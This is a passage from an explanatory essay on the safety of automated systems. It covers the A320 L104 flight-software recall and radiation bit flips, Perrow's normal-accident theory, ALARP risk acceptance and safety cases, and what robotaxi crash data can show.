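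The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Its preliminary report, released in January 2026, mentions the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", a finding that came from Airbus. The European regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026) used the same words six months later. It replaced the emergency order of November 2025 and still bans L104 from the affected aircraft, but it lets airlines install approved later standards as well as L103+.

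Radiation flips bits in aircraft all the time, usually without consequences. During a solar storm on November 11, 2025, while the fleet was still flying with L104, radiation at cruising altitude reached its highest level in almost 20 years. Researchers at the University of Surrey put the peak at about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory, according to the SIDC. At that rate, 6,000 flight computers in the air with a megabyte each would have had a total of about 360 flipped bits an hour. The storm raised the radiation dose nearly tenfold, so the same computers might have about 36 an hour on an ordinary day.

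In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) could at first see only one way for new software to make a computer more vulnerable to a particle, which was to remove code that had made the earlier version resilient. Dewi Daniels, who helped write the current standard for airborne software, proposes another in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). He suspects that the new software, L104, added functions that no other channel cross-checked, and that it did not sufficiently protect the data they used. He calls this a guess, since Airbus had released no further information.

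When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the software kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit flipped. The shuttle could store its speed the same way, as 1010, 1010 and 0101. If a particle changed one copy, the software would detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. The copies are needed even with error-correcting memory, which does not protect data in the processor's registers and cache. But programmers have to apply the protection to each critical value, so they can forget it when they add a new one.

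Whether or not Daniels is right, Airbus found that L104 had a vulnerability that L103+ did not, on the same hardware and under the same radiation. Nobody can remove cosmic rays, and a software change appears to have weakened the aircraft's tolerance of them, so evidence that an old software version tolerates a fault doesn't automatically apply to a new one.

Suppose an update gives the shuttle a table of speed limits near schools, and the programmers forget to protect it. If 1% of harmful bit flips hit the table, coverage falls from 99.95% to about 98.95%, and unhandled faults become 21 times as frequent. The team will miss the mistake if it only repeats its old injections at the old memory locations, because the shuttle will handle those as well as before. If it instead spreads 3,000 injections over all the data that matters, about 30 will hit the table and reveal the mistake.

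Airbus developed the L104 software to make the aircraft safer. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among measures against loss of control in flight. After a failure had disabled the normal protections, L104 limited how far the pilots could raise the nose, which delays a stall. It also kept those protections working after certain double failures. Airlines that returned to L103+ removed the vulnerability but lost these benefits.

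### Perrow's case against added safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents helps explain how a safety upgrade created a new danger. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. Such systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little room to intervene.

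When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a few minor failures can combine into a disaster before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system is built, not because it happens often. If a system is only complex, small failures still combine in unexpected ways, but people have time to work out what is happening. If it is only tightly coupled, failures spread fast but along familiar paths.

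He argues that added safeguards do not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose builders added zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safeguards can also encourage people to run a system faster or closer to its limits.

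Perrow weighed each risky technology's potential for catastrophe against what people would lose by doing without it. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aviation.

Other examples from aviation fit his argument. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to the SIDC's summary of the Australian investigation, a faulty unit sent false spikes in the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers, which are supposed to prevent a stall, responded by pushing the nose down. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function that automatically lowered the nose to make the aircraft handle predictably at steep angles. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and bad readings led to two crashes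 in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear plant, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. Perrow had argued that no organisation can meet the demands of tight coupling and complexity at once, because tight coupling needs strict central control while complexity needs people on the spot who are free to improvise. The Berkeley group found that carrier crews follow the chain of command in routine work, but when the pace rises, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can stop a landing. The crews also train constantly and report their own mistakes.

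Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the high-reliability view, but he found many near-accidents, and safeguards had contributed to some of them. In 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US air base at Thule, Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a radar failure from an attack. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would in a real attack.

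Aviation's overall record is the best evidence on the other side. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that commercial flying killed one passenger per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Aircraft became far more automated over that period, yet the risk fell by a factor of almost 40, even with the two 737 MAX crashes included. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits the protections in computer-controlled flight with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90%. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and the older aircraft in the comparison differ in other ways too.

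This record refutes the strong claim that added safeguards must make a complex system more dangerous overall. It is consistent with Perrow's recommendation, since he put aviation among the systems to keep and improve. Aviation also has advantages that other systems lack: millions of flights a year to learn from, accidents of limited size, and regulators who can ground a fleet within a day.

Better evidence could help researchers choose between the two theories. Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow defined complexity and coupling so loosely that people can apply the terms after an accident to whatever has just failed. Researchers could meet this objection by having independent raters score systems for both properties before anyone counts the accidents. If the scores predicted accidents even among well-run organisations, that would support Perrow. Evidence that training and reporting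 explained large differences in accident records between operators of the same equipment would support the Berkeley group.

A single safeguard should prevent more accidents than it causes. This is hard to test for the pitch limit because significant upsets are rare. An Airbus brochure reports only about one every two years, so researchers would wait about 20 years for ten cases. The same brochure lists the limit on 20% of the A320 family, presumably aircraft with software that the ban does not cover, so similar aircraft fly with and without it. But to compare them, researchers would have to rely on simulators and on reports of smaller events.

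Counting accidents doesn't help us judge the systems Perrow most wanted to abandon. After eighty years without an accidental nuclear war, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one every 27 years. Perrow's argument is strongest for systems where a single accident would be intolerable, because people have to decide whether to keep them before the evidence exists.

The shuttle is a milder case because it can usually stop, which gives people time to understand a problem. Its designers can preserve that time by choosing lower speeds and longer distances instead of adding another device. They can also lose it without noticing, for instance by making a whole fleet depend on a few remote operators.

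### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after testing, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set out a widely used scheme for this in 2001. An activity that exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator usually requires no further measures. Between those levels, the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle applies, and the operator may refuse a further measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

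Suppose the people most exposed to the shuttles have a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, which is in the middle range. A second laser scanner costs £5,000, so fitting 1,000 shuttles costs £5 million. The team expects the scanners to prevent one death over their lifetime, and British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. The cost is then 2.5 times the benefit, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the company should buy the scanners. At £40,000 each, the ratio would be 20, and the company could reasonably refuse. British law doesn't set an exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

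The return to L103+ easily passes this test on labour cost. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), about 550 US aircraft needed the change, at $255 each, or $140,250 in total. That figure excludes parts, cancelled flights and the stalls that the new software might have prevented. A full ALARP assessment would have to weigh those stalls against the risk of an overloaded structure.

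The calculation requires an estimate of how many deaths a measure will prevent. The company can get this estimate from its records for brake wear, but not for an undiscovered design fault. With no good estimate available, a company that wants to save money can choose a low one.

Comparing the machine with people avoids putting a price on a life. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

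Total injuries can also fall while one group is hurt more often. Suppose minibuses with human drivers injure eight passengers and two pedestrians a year on a route, and the shuttles that replace them injure two passengers and four pedestrians. Injuries fall by 40%, but twice as many pedestrians are hurt, and pedestrians gain the least from the service.

For both criteria, the developers need an argument that the shuttle meets them. This argument is usually a safety case, which the new UN rules on driverless vehicles also require. The developers might claim that unhandled faults cause fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and support this with the measured fault rate, the fault-injection results and reasons to believe that the injected faults resemble real ones. A reader who doubts the claim can then see which of these to challenge.

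A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a conclusion everyone has already accepted. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Companies can reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for reasons the case is wrong.

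Once the shuttles are in service, the company can check its safety case against the faults that occur. At 99.9% coverage, it should expect about one unhandled fault a year. Four in one year would have a probability of just over 1%, so the company should then conclude that its coverage is probably lower than it claimed. It can learn faster by also counting the errors that the shuttles correct, as the A380 landing-gear software that Daniels worked on did by keeping a permanent count of its data corruptions. A rising count would be a sign of a problem, such as a bad batch of chips, long before a faulty chip caused a crash.

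### What robotaxi crash data can show

Waymo has by far the most driverless miles in the United States, and its own researchers have produced the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 for the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The uncertainty range was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes. Waymo reports about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

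Bias alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, but their exact size depends on the human benchmark. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs. Researchers therefore adjust the human rate upwards, here by a factor of about 1.5. A robotaxi with 80% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted rate has about 71% fewer than the unadjusted one.

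There is not yet enough data to tell whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A fleet that had fatal accidents at the same rate as American drivers, about one per 100 million miles, would have a 28% chance of driving 127 million miles without one. Crash counts also include collisions that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

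All these miles also come from particular places and software versions. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the figures provide almost no evidence about the closed freeway lanes that its cars later entered. No one reported an injury from the eleven incidents in autumn 2026, so a crash comparison would not count them. A company with an excellent crash record can therefore still have a fault that will eventually kill a road worker.

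Comparing companies is even harder. NHTSA collects crash reports from all of them but not the miles each fleet drives, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to supervise, has asked the agency to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's crashes but can't judge what the car did wrong or how many more crashes there would have been without the supervisor.

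### Who decides and who bears the risk

For the A320, the manufacturer found the problem and proposed a remedy, and the regulators made the remedy compulsory. The FAA acted without the usual public comment because the danger to passengers justified the haste. Airlines lost flights, and passengers were stranded. The 22 people hurt on Flight 1230 had no part in the decision to install L104 and could not have known which software their aircraft was running.

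Airline passengers choose to fly, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi hasn't agreed to the risk, and the company that decides how fast the car may go also collects the fare. If the car injures someone, the company may have to pay damages and could lose its permit, as Cruise did, so it has a strong reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for a small firm that would go bankrupt before it paid the damages.

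In a similar conflict, the US military follows MIL-STD-882E, under which the higher the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree first. A city could apply the same rule to the shuttle by requiring an elected council and somebody who speaks for pedestrians along the route to consent before the service starts and after any change that raises the risk. They would need to see the safety case to give meaningful consent, but companies often treat much of the evidence in it as a trade secret.
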